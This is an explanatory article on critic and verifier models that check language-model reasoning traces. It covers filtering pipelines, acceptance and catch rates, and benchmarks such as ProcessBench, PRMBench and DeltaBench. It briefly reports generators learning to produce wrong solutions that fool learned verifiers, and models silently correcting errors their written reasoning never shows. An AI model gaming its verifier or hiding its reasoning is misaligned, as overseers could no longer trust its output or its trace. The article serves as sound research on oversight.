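# Can critic models catch errors in long reasoning traces, and what does filtering by them do to accuracy?

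## What critics and filters do to a model's solutions

A critic model is a language model that reads a worked solution, usually one written by another model, and reports whether and where it contains an error. AI developers use critics to discard bad solutions before anyone relies on them, to choose which solutions to train on, and to supervise work that people cannot check by hand. Critics read reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes on its way to an answer. A long trace runs to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and often includes false starts and self-corrections.

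Take an invented problem. A 240-litre tank is one quarter full. A pump adds 12 litres a minute while a leak drains 4. How long does the tank take to fill? A model answers:

1. A quarter of 240 is 60, so the tank starts with 60 litres.
2. It needs another 240 − 60 = 180 litres.
3. The pump moves 12 litres a minute and the leak moves 4, so the level rises by 12 + 4 = 16 litres a minute.
4. 180 ÷ 16 = 11.25.
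5. The tank is full after 11.25 minutes.

Step 3 is wrong. The leak takes water out, so the tank gains 8 litres a minute and fills in 22.5 minutes. Checkers differ in how much of this they report.

| Form of output | What a good checker returns for the tank solution |
|---|---|
| Whole-solution verdict | Incorrect |
| First-error location | Step 3 |
| Score per step | 0.98, 0.97, 0.05, 0.60, 0.60 |
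| Written critique | "Step 3 adds the leak to the pump. The net rate is 12 − 4 = 8 litres a minute, so the answer should be 22.5 minutes." |

A filter needs only the checker's verdict on whether a solution is correct. Asking the checker to locate the error is a stricter test, because a model can often guess "incorrect" without finding an error. To discourage such guessing, *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a checker with a penalty equal to the distance between the step it names and the true error, divided by the number of steps. In a five-step solution with its error at step 3, the penalty for naming step 5 is 2/5 of a point.

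Researchers usually ask for the first error because later steps are hard to grade. Step 4 above, for example, divides correctly but by the wrong number, so two careful graders could disagree about whether it is an error. The step scores also have to be combined into one score for the whole solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives the probability that every step is right. For the tank solution, whose five scores are made up, the product is about 0.02.

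### Generators, critics and other verifiers

The model that wrote the tank solution is the generator. Anything that accepts, rejects or scores its work is a verifier. A critic is a verifier that writes out its judgement, usually with a verdict at the end. A process reward model scores each step, and an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. Process reward models traditionally write nothing, but some now overlap with critics. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a process reward model from 2025 that writes a rationale before it labels a step.

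Some verifiers need no trained judge. Unit tests run a program on inputs with known correct outputs. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every inference follows from its rules. Majority vote picks the most common final answer without checking the reasoning, so if six of ten samples add the leak to the pump, the vote returns 11.25. Even comparison with an answer key can fail. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that treats "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers.

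*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws its main distinction between learned verifiers, which predict correctness, and programmatic checks, which test it. A generator can learn to produce wrong solutions that a learned verifier accepts. Programmatic checks are less vulnerable to this, but a unit test covers only the inputs its author included.

### From N samples to one answer

The basic filtering pipeline has four stages:

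1. The generator writes N solutions to the same problem, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The critic reads each solution and accepts or rejects it.
3. The system discards the rejected solutions. This is rejection sampling.
4. The system submits one of the remainder, which it picks at random, by score or by a vote.

If the critic rejects everything, the system can draw more samples or decline to answer.

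Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions, of which 40 are correct, and a critic sorts them like this:

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong solutions | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The **true acceptance rate** is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The **false acceptance rate** is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts, here 15 of 60, or 25%. The **catch rate** is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects, here 45 of 60, or 75%. The catch rate equals one minus the false acceptance rate.

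A solution picked at random from the original set is correct 40% of the time. After filtering, 36 of the 51 remaining solutions are correct, or about 71%. On a single task, that share is the precision ceiling, which limits how much extra samples can raise accuracy.

The names for these rates are easy to misread because papers define "positive" differently. An accepted wrong solution is a false positive if "positive" means a correct solution, but a false negative if it means a detected error. Some papers also use "false positive" for a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

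A filter can only choose among the solutions the generator produces. **Coverage** is the probability that at least one of N sampled solutions is correct. If the generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.4, coverage is 92% with five samples. At p = 0.01, it is 5% with five samples and 63% with a hundred. When a hundred samples do include a correct solution, there is typically only one, and the critic in the table would accept about 25 of the 99 wrong ones.

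*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, up to 10,000 times on each of 128 competition-style mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority vote or a reward model had to choose the answer, the largest accuracy gain over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because the selectors often missed correct solutions among the samples. More samples did help on a set of real software bugs, where unit tests served as the verifier. One open model fixed 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The models and selectors date from 2024, so the figures are dated, but coverage will still exceed accuracy whenever a selector misses correct solutions.

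### Where no answer key exists

A developer with an answer key can do most of this filtering by comparing final answers. Benchmarks and many training problems have keys, but a new question from a user does not, and a proof has no short final answer to compare. Lightman and colleagues worked on problems with easy-to-check answers and expected answers in more complex domains not to be easy to check.

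A solution can also match the answer key when its reasoning is wrong. If step 3 of the tank solution were changed to "the average of 12 and 4 is 8, so the level rises by 8 litres a minute", the method would be wrong but the final answer would be 22.5 minutes, which is correct. Averaging gives the right rate here only because 12 is three times 4. With a leak of 3 litres a minute, it would give 7.5 litres a minute, but the true rate is 9.

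Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such cases into six kinds by reading a small model's solutions. The averaging trick fits the kind they call numerical coincidence; their own example cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In other solutions the model generalizes from a few cases, divides by a quantity without ruling out zero, assumes a convenient special case, or makes a slip that happens not to affect the final answer. In the sixth kind, the "miracle step", a confused derivation suddenly produces the right expression. Memory may partly explain these steps. When the team made the model answer without any working, the right answer was among its top 64 guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% for the other kinds.

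How often a correct answer rests on flawed reasoning depends on the model and the judge. Ding and colleagues define a "flawed positive" as a solution whose answer matches the key although at least one step is logically invalid, and they found that 20–40% of the correct-answer solutions from three open models were flawed positives. However, their judge was a language model, and they note that many such judges flag trivial issues like unsimplified fractions. Human readers on Mang and colleagues' project found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The 32 questions in that test were chosen because a weaker model had only ever answered them correctly through bad reasoning, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an earlier gap of around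 16 percentage points between correct answers and correct reasoning, and reports that in its own tests the gap shrinks for the best and largest models. The problem is therefore probably smaller in frontier models than the 2025 figures suggest, but developers still can't use an answer key to identify which solutions have it.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The pipeline is based on the expectation that a model can recognise a good solution more reliably than it can produce one. Factoring is a clear example of a problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trial division means trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on up to the twenty-fourth prime, 89, while checking that 8,633 = 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. The gap is far larger for bigger numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical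 method for recovering them from the product on an ordinary computer.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) gives a reason to expect something similar in language models. A verifier often chooses between two words, true and false, while a generator must pick a long sequence of words, and each choice compounds the difficulty. The same paper warns that researchers use "generation–verification gap" for several distinct phenomena. V and colleagues observe that some tasks are instead easy to solve and hard to verify.

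It is unclear how well critic models can check long informal proofs, which use ordinary prose and symbols and leave small steps to the reader. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted the ten problems of First Proof, a test built from research results that mathematicians had proved but not yet released. According to OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, the company at first believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further outside analysis. Google DeepMind's system appeared to solve six of the problems, but Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that experts disagreed about one of them.

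Checkers also reject good proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge marked three proofs as missing a case because the human proof it compared them with covered cubes as well as squares. The propositions were only about squares, and two experts overruled the judge.

The longer a solution is, the more likely a critic is to reject it when it is correct or accept it when it is wrong. If a critic wrongly faults one sound step in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 63% of flawless hundred-step proofs. A more lenient critic accepts wrong proofs that fail at a single step, which may look plausible. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that models had learned the form of graduate-level argument but often got the precise implications wrong. In fields such as analysis, average marks reached about 0.88 out of 1 even where fewer proofs cleared 0.9, the mark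 for a logically complete proof. Reading such work takes so much effort that First Proof's third batch, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes it, allowed a wrong proof to score lower than a blank submission.

One option is to change what the checker has to read. OpenAI released its claimed solution to a famous problem about fluid flow, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), as both a prose write-up and a Lean proof. Mathematicians told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that they believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but had great difficulty gaining any understanding from it. A computer can check the Lean version line by line, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. This supports the caution in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) that verification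 is easy only once somebody has specified what counts as correct, and that writing the specification is itself a generation task. Most reasoning traces have no Lean version, so the critic has to check the prose.

### History

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, gave the sample-and-rank method for mathematics its familiar form. The team had a generator write 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems, labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model to predict the label. At test time, this verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The team argued that verification is generally simpler than generation, but some of their results suggested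 limits. Accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attributed to solutions that fool the verifier. A large generator with a small verifier also did better than the reverse, which suggested that the verifier was often using coarse cues instead of checking the work. Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, replaced the final-answer label with a human label on every step up to the first mistake. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The process reward model they trained on it picked correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems. On recent exam questions, with 100 samples each, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different data, so the team repeated the comparison at small scale on identical solutions, with the large process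 model supplying the labels, and step-level supervision again did better. Because human step labels are expensive, later work looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces this work through two earlier methods to its own. Math-Shepherd estimates a step's quality by sampling continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer, and OmegaPRM scales that up with tree search. LeanPRM takes step labels from Lean and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary prose.

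## How to test whether a critic catches errors

To test a critic, a developer runs it on solutions whose errors are known and counts how often its verdicts are right. The result can depend as much on the test's design as on the critic.

### What the critic has to return

In the simplest test, a critic gives one verdict per solution. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) built an early version in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, using about 3,000 model responses to questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Answer keys and unit tests showed which responses were correct, so nobody had to read them. The team picked convincing wrong answers, such as the one a model gave most often, because obvious mistakes do little to distinguish strong critics from weak ones. Medium-sized and smaller models did about as well as random guessing.

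Critics score lower on first-error tests, which require them to name the first wrong step, than on tests that only ask whether a solution is flawed. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on olympiad solutions. It rejected 94% of the flawed ones but, when asked directly for the first wrong step, named it correctly in only 63%. A filter needs only the rejection, so a first-error score can understate how well a critic would filter. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats rejecting flawed solutions and locating the first error as different properties and recommends that researchers report both.

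Other tests have the critic judge every step, and their builders must decide whether a step that follows from an earlier mistake counts as wrong. Suppose a critic marks only step 3 in the tank solution, which adds the leak to the pump. It has found one of three faulty steps if steps 4 and 5 count as wrong for using that result, but the only faulty step if they count as right because their own logic is sound. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests judges of tool-using agents, reports every-step and first-error accuracy separately.

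In long traces the model may also notice a mistake and withdraw it, so a test has to define whether a withdrawn mistake counts as an error. *GRACE* (2026) tests reasoning about a supplied text. Of its traces with at least one step unfaithful to that text, 49.5% still reached the right answer, some because the model corrected itself. DeltaBench, a benchmark of long traces covered in the next section, labels sections of a trace instead of single steps.

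### ProcessBench and PRMBench

Two benchmarks from around the start of 2025 differ in these choices. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and the errors are the models' own. The critic returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds no error.

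Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics read each solution, and the team added up to two more if needed until three agreed. It discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, and these made up most of the roughly 30% it discarded overall. The benchmark is probably easier than real work because it leaves out the solutions experts disagreed about. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

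The table gives percentages for five of the critics. The first number in each cell is the share of wrong solutions in which the critic correctly located the error, and the second is the share of correct solutions that it judged to be correct.

| Critic | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 32.4 / 91.7 | 14.2 / 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8 / 96.9 | 36.6 / 90.9 |
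| GPT-4o | 70.0 / 91.2 | 45.2 / 65.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 / 95.3 | 55.7 / 68.0 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 / 97.9 | 74.8 / 91.7 |

The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still useful. Every critic was less reliable at finding errors than at recognizing correct work. Prompted reasoning models did best, and the existing process reward models fell furthest behind on hard problems. *LSR-Ben* (2026) still uses the benchmark alongside its own questions.

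*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses errors injected into correct solutions. GPT-4o rewrote solutions from PRM800K to contain a chosen kind of flaw, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Injection saves labelling work because the builder already knows where the error is. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) used injection to test a judge of software-vulnerability analyses, for which no labelled reasoning errors existed. However, Pandit and colleagues point out that injected errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally.

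Some labels for injected errors are also debatable. Volunteers checked a tenth of the PRMBench cases and judged a little over 92% of the changes correct. In one trigonometry solution, the altered reasoning uses the formula for a sum of sines where it needs a product. The next step states the sum formula correctly, but the benchmark labels that step wrong too, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost credit for accepting it. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as faults, although a filter should accept them.

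The best of 25 models scored 68.8 on PRMBench, compared with 50 for random guessing and 83.8 for human volunteers. Several process reward models approved almost every step. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of faulty ones.

Song and colleagues then used seven process reward models to pick the best of eight solutions, and found almost no correlation between how well a model picked and its PRMBench score. Math-Shepherd-7B scored 47.0 on the benchmark, which is below chance, yet it picked a correct answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a model that scored 65.5. The seven models' picking accuracies were within three points of each other, so the experiment could hardly have detected a correlation. It does show that a step-level score is a poor substitute for testing a critic on the task it will be used for.

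The source of the labels can matter more than any of this. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic that did not know which answers were right rejected 181 of 195 traces with correct answers. A human reviewer read eight of those rejections and agreed with all of them, but labels based on the answer key would count all 181 as mistakes by the critic.

### Two rates and the scores built from them

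Plain accuracy is misleading when most solutions are correct. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right on 90% of questions: a rater who accepts everything is then 90% accurate without reading anything. Researchers avoid this by measuring the true acceptance rate, T, and the catch rate, C, separately and then averaging them:

- Balanced accuracy = (T + C) / 2
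- Balanced F1 = 2TC / (T + C)

A critic that accepts 98% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones has a catch rate of 2%. Its balanced accuracy is (0.98 + 0.02) / 2 = 50%, and its balanced F1 is 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 1.00, or about 4%. Balanced F1 reflects the gap between the two rates, but a higher score doesn't always mean a better filter. A critic that decides by coin toss scores 50% on both measures and is just as useless for filtering. Whenever the acceptance rate for correct solutions and the catch rate add up to 100%, the critic accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate, so filtering doesn't change accuracy.

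Two critics can have the same balanced accuracy and balanced F1 but make different kinds of mistakes. If 40% of a generator's solutions are correct, a critic that accepts 95% of the correct solutions (T) and rejects 55% of the wrong ones (C) leaves a pool that is 58% correct. With the two rates swapped, the pool is 88% correct, but the critic discards 45% of the correct solutions. Both critics have a balanced accuracy of 75% and a balanced F1 of about 70%.

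A reader can recover the two rates from a paper that publishes only the combined scores. The rates add up to twice the balanced accuracy (BA), and their product is F1 × BA, so they equal

BA ± √(BA² − F1 × BA).

For GPT-4.1's whole-solution verdicts, Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.5894 and a balanced F1 of 0.3355. The square root is 0.387, which gives rates of 0.976 and 0.203. The formula doesn't determine which of these is the catch rate, but Pandit and colleagues explain that weak critics mark nearly everything correct, so it is 0.203. For GPT-5 in the same test, the catch rate is the higher of the two rates.

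The method works only with unrounded scores. If a paper gives both scores as 82%, the underlying rates could be equal or as much as 18 points apart. The method also fails on ordinary F1, which combines precision with either the catch rate or the true acceptance rate, and so changes with the share of wrong solutions in the test. Zheng and colleagues call their balanced version "F1", while the PRMBench score is a weighted sum of two ordinary F1 scores.

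False positive rates from different papers can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a false positive is a critic's endorsement of a wrong answer, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) likewise uses the term for flawed proofs that a verifier accepted. A paper that treats a detected error as the positive result would instead use it for a correct solution that the critic rejected. A false positive rate of 5% means that the critic catches 95% of wrong answers under the first definition, but that it accepts 95% of correct ones under the second. Song and colleagues use the term in a third way, for a solution that looks correct but contains errors.

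### Unstable verdicts and lucky ones

A critic may change its verdict when asked again. Two critics could each catch 75% of wrong solutions but differ in consistency. One catches the same three quarters every time. The other has a 75% chance of catching any given wrong solution, so two of its verdicts on the same one agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Asking again can help the second critic but not the first, and a single run can't distinguish them. High agreement between runs doesn't show that a critic is accurate, because a critic that accepts every solution always agrees with itself.

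The method of sampling a critic's verdict can matter as much as the choice of model. On one ProcessBench subset of olympiad problems, QwQ-32B-Preview had a balanced F1 of 34.6 when it always chose the most probable next token, and 57.8 with a majority vote over eight random samples. Llama-3.3-70B rose only from 46.0 to 46.7. The comparison changed both the sampling and the voting, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of voting.

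The effect of prompt wording is less predictable. Adding one or two worked examples to the prompt changed three models' PRMBench scores by less than 1.5 points, but on proofs, different instructions changed some critics' scores by more than ten points, as a later section describes. Because a score applies to a model with a particular prompt, the developer should test the critic with the prompt that the pipeline will use.

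A critic can also be right by luck. If it rejects the tank solution because "step 2 should use 240 litres", a whole-solution test gives it full credit for the correct verdict even though the objection is false. Other critics rely on what they are told instead of checking for themselves. In the debate study, the judge model gpt-oss did its own checking when it had no agreement between the debaters to rely on. Once it had opening statements from both the proposer and the critic, it tended to rely on those instead, even in cases where its verdict was correct. A judge like that may fail when both debaters are wrong.

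Asking a critic to locate the first error exposes some verdicts that were correct by luck. *RealCritic* (2025) judges a critique by the correction it leads to, and adds a check for critics that solve the problem themselves before writing the critique. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts an objection only if it comes with evidence that a verifier can confirm, such as a counterexample. This works without an answer key, but an answer that survives may still be wrong, because the test is limited by the available critics and checking budget.

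### Running a labelled pilot

Public benchmarks are useful for drawing up a shortlist. A developer who wants to know how a critic will perform on a particular task needs a small test built from that task:

1. Sample solutions from the generator that the pipeline will use, at their natural length. Use many problems with one or two solutions each, because a generator often repeats the same mistake on the same problem.
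2. Write down what counts as wrong before anyone labels. The rule should cover correct answers with faulty steps, mistakes that the trace later withdraws, and missing justifications.
3. Have at least two qualified people label each solution without seeing the critic's verdict. If that costs too much, let a second strong model label everything and have people settle the disagreements. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* did this for 17 disagreements and found that its verifier had been too permissive in ten and too strict in two. People should also read a random sample of the agreements, since two models can miss the same error.
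4. Choose the prompt, and any score threshold, on a separate set of solutions. LSR-Ben sets its thresholds this way.
5. Run the critic at least twice on each solution. Report the true acceptance rate, the catch rate and the repeat agreement separately.
6. Read a sample of the critiques behind correct rejections and count how many name a real error.

The number of wrong solutions determines how precisely the pilot measures the catch rate. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals for a critic that catches 80% of wrong solutions. The last column assumes that 40% of the generator's solutions are correct and that the critic accepts 90% of those.

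| Wrong solutions in the pilot | Caught | Interval for the catch rate | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 64% to 84% |
| 500 | 400 | 76% to 83% | 72% to 78% |

Fifty wrong solutions are enough to rule out a critic that catches a fifth of errors, but not to choose between critics that catch 75% and 85%. About 200 narrow the interval to 74% to 85%. The uncertainty in the true acceptance rate depends on the number of correct solutions. If the generator is wrong 10% of the time, a random sample needs about 5,000 solutions to contain 500 wrong ones. A developer with an answer key can reduce the labelling by oversampling solutions with wrong answers. The sample should also include some flawed solutions with correct answers, because the key can't catch those errors.

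## How well critics find errors in long reasoning traces

ProcessBench and similar tests use solutions much shorter than the traces that reasoning models now write. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Jury* that ProcessBench solutions average about 260 tokens for grade-school problems and 760 for olympiad problems. They also found that traces from Nemotron-3-Super, an open reasoning model from Nvidia, averaged 13,025 tokens on the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A critic has more to check in a trace that long, and it also has to work out which errors still matter, because the model may have corrected some of them later in the trace.

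### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which tests critics on long traces. It holds 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The problems include 562 in mathematics and 373 in programming, and the rest cover science and general reasoning. The traces average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

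Labelling every step of a long reasoning trace is slow, so GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, each covering one subtask such as analysing the problem or checking a result. A trace has 16 sections on average. People with master's degrees or doctorates in the relevant subjects then recorded whether each section contained an error, where the error began and whether the section helped towards the answer. Three annotators and two reviewers worked on each trace, at a cost of about $15.

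The critic has to list every section that contains an error. For each trace, an F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged sections that contain an error) and recall (the share of sections with an error that the critic flags). Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all traces. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage for eight of the models.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Macro-F1 |
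|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process reward model) | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

GPT-4-turbo had the highest score of the models tested, mostly because it found more of the bad sections. Its recall was twice o1-preview's, while its precision was only seven points higher. GPT-4-turbo found at least one error in 69% of traces, against 41% for DeepSeek-R1. A filter using either critic would have rejected somewhat more of these flawed traces, since it would also reject a trace when the critic flagged only correct sections.

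Critics scored markedly lower on traces of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000–3,000. Process reward models scored lower overall, but their scores changed less with length, which He and colleagues attribute to their scoring one section at a time. Some of the critics' decline may come from the metric. A critic that flags every section has an F1 of 33% on a five-section trace with one bad section, but 6% on a thirty-section trace with one. Longer traces probably also come from harder problems. Both effects should lower the process reward models' scores too, but those held steady, so length itself probably did make errors harder for the critics to find. This comparison is rough because the process reward models' scores were already lower and had less room to fall.

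Most models were best at detecting calculation errors and worst at detecting strategy errors, meaning a badly chosen approach. DeepSeek-V3's F1 was 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A critic can check 180 ÷ 16 by redoing the division, but recognising a bad strategy requires knowing how the problem should be solved.

The three models that wrote the traces also served as critics. Each did worse on its own traces than on the others', and DeepSeek-R1's score fell the most, by 36%. One explanation is that a model repeats its original misunderstanding when it checks its work. Another is that DeepSeek-R1's own errors were probably harder to find, since calculation errors, the easiest kind to find, made up only 3.1% of the errors in its traces but 17.9% of those in QwQ's. Separating the two explanations would require another critic to judge both models' traces.

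### How far to trust the scores

He et al. first checked the final answers automatically, and people read only the traces whose answers looked wrong. Depending on the subject, 58% to 72% of the generated traces had correct answers, so the benchmark leaves out most of what the models wrote. Researchers can use it to measure how often a critic misses errors, but not how often it rejects a good trace.

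The results for process reward models depend on the threshold for flagging a section. The team flagged a section if its score fell more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole benchmark. With a threshold at the fifth percentile of scores instead, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 46.5, higher than any critic. The team considers this an overestimate because the rule always flags a fixed share of sections. The number is also doubtful because flagging one section in twenty gives less than one flag per trace, too few to produce the reported recall of 74% at a precision of 40%. Looking at the section each model scored lowest avoids the need for a threshold. For the 7B model, that section contained an error in 49% of traces, so it ranks sections better than its macro-F1 suggests.

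The poor results of reasoning models are surprising, because o1-mini had the best scores among the ProcessBench critics in the previous section. The team sorted the failures by cause and found that small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) tended to solve the problem instead of criticising the solution. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview also ignored the instructions at times, and o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to assume the trace was right. A different prompt might have prevented some of these failures, so the scores may understate how well these models could find errors.

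### Newer critics

Wang and colleagues ran models from 2025 and 2026 on 1,226 of the DeltaBench traces, using a more detailed prompt and the benchmark's own scoring. GPT-5.4 scored 47.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.4. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored between 37.9 and 39.7, and a jury of those three runs scored 47.9 after debate. Opus returned empty responses for the other ten traces, which were the longest in the benchmark.

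All three are reasoning models, and even the weakest scored about ten points above DeepSeek-R1. So the 2025 result seems to reflect the particular models tested, and it is no longer a reason to avoid using reasoning models as critics.

The best single-critic score has risen only from 40.8 to 47.2. GPT-5.4's balanced F1 over steps is 83.9 on Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad solutions from Pandit and colleagues, but 61.8 on DeltaBench. Length may explain part of the gap, since Hard2Verify solutions average about 2,000 tokens.

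The labels may account for more. According to Wang and colleagues, DeltaBench's scoring code counts a section as bad if annotators marked it either erroneous or unhelpful, so a critic that flags only errors loses credit when it passes over an unhelpful section that contains none. Under the newer prompt, critics also had to flag every section that builds on an earlier error, and the annotators may have labelled such sections differently.

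The scoring also discards any flag after the last annotated section, which makes critics look more precise than they are. GPT-5.4's average precision is 43% under this rule. When every flag counts, only 17% of its flags match a label, and it flags about 39% of the sections that have no label. The rule can also reward indiscriminate flagging. Suppose the last annotated section of a trace is the eighth, and two of the eight are bad. A critic that flags everything would get 25% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 40%, about the same as GPT-4-turbo's average. A macro-F1 in the forties is therefore weak evidence of skill, and the small improvement since 2025 is weak evidence that critics have stopped improving.

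Later work on long traces has relied more on models to supply or check the labels. *ReasoningLens* (2026) describes LensBench, which was built by injecting errors into long traces because natural errors are spread unevenly across types. GPT-5.4 first filtered out traces that already contained errors, but any error it missed could remain in a trace treated as clean.

*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to locate errors in traces with wrong answers. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, confirmed errors at 42 of 48 sampled locations. If Sol is a reliable judge, Astra's precision on such traces is between about 75% and 94%, far above the DeltaBench figures. But no person checked the sample, and two models from one developer may make the same mistakes. Nobody counted the errors Astra missed.

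### Errors that the final answer doesn't depend on

A long trace includes false starts, so an error in it may not affect the answer. The tank problem from the first section, whose correct answer is 22.5 minutes, illustrates this.

| What happens to the error | Example | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model repairs it | "12 + 4 = 16. Wait, the leak takes water out, so 12 − 4 = 8." | 22.5, correct |
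| The model abandons the branch | It starts to track the water level minute by minute, makes a slip, and goes back to the simple method | 22.5, correct |
| The error lies dormant | It remarks that 240 litres is about 80 gallons, which is wrong, and never uses the figure | 22.5, correct |
| The error persists | It adds the leak to the pump and carries on with 16 litres a minute | 11.25, wrong |
| The answer departs from the trace | The trace ends at 11.25, but the model then answers 22.5 | 22.5, correct |

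A critic that points out the error in any of these rows has read the trace correctly, but a filter that rejects every trace with an error would discard four correct answers to remove one wrong one. The critic therefore has to find the error and then follow it through the rest of the trace. *ExComm* (2026) asked a critic to report whether the solver later recovered from each error, and considers this harder than finding the error. It gave the critic a reference solution, which a filter for new questions would not have.

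The critic also can't rely on a model's re-checking of its work as evidence that the model has fixed anything. In the DeltaBench traces, annotators judged about 68% of these passages, called reflections, to be useless.

In the last row of the table, the model corrects an error silently, meaning that its reasoning ends in a wrong answer but its final answer is right. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, produced this case deliberately by inserting an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters corrected the error silently in 55–78% of cases and openly in fewer than 6%. On competition problems, the rate of silent corrections fell to 41–59%. Qwen3-4B corrected more errors openly than silently, with rates of 43%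 and 20% on grade-school problems and 82% and 11% on competition problems.

The team concluded that the models detect the error internally without writing it down. It used newly written problems to check whether the models had memorised the answers to public ones, and it hid the question, leaving only the corrupted reasoning, to check whether they were ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. The effect persisted in both tests.

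Silent correction was rare when no error had been inserted. The highest rate was 1.9% of traces, for the 8-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, or about one in nine of the traces in which its reasoning had ended in a wrong answer. Silent correction will therefore seldom affect a filter used on ordinary traces. It could be common in a test that injects errors, and if the test labels each trace by its final answer, the critic's correct objections would be counted as false alarms.

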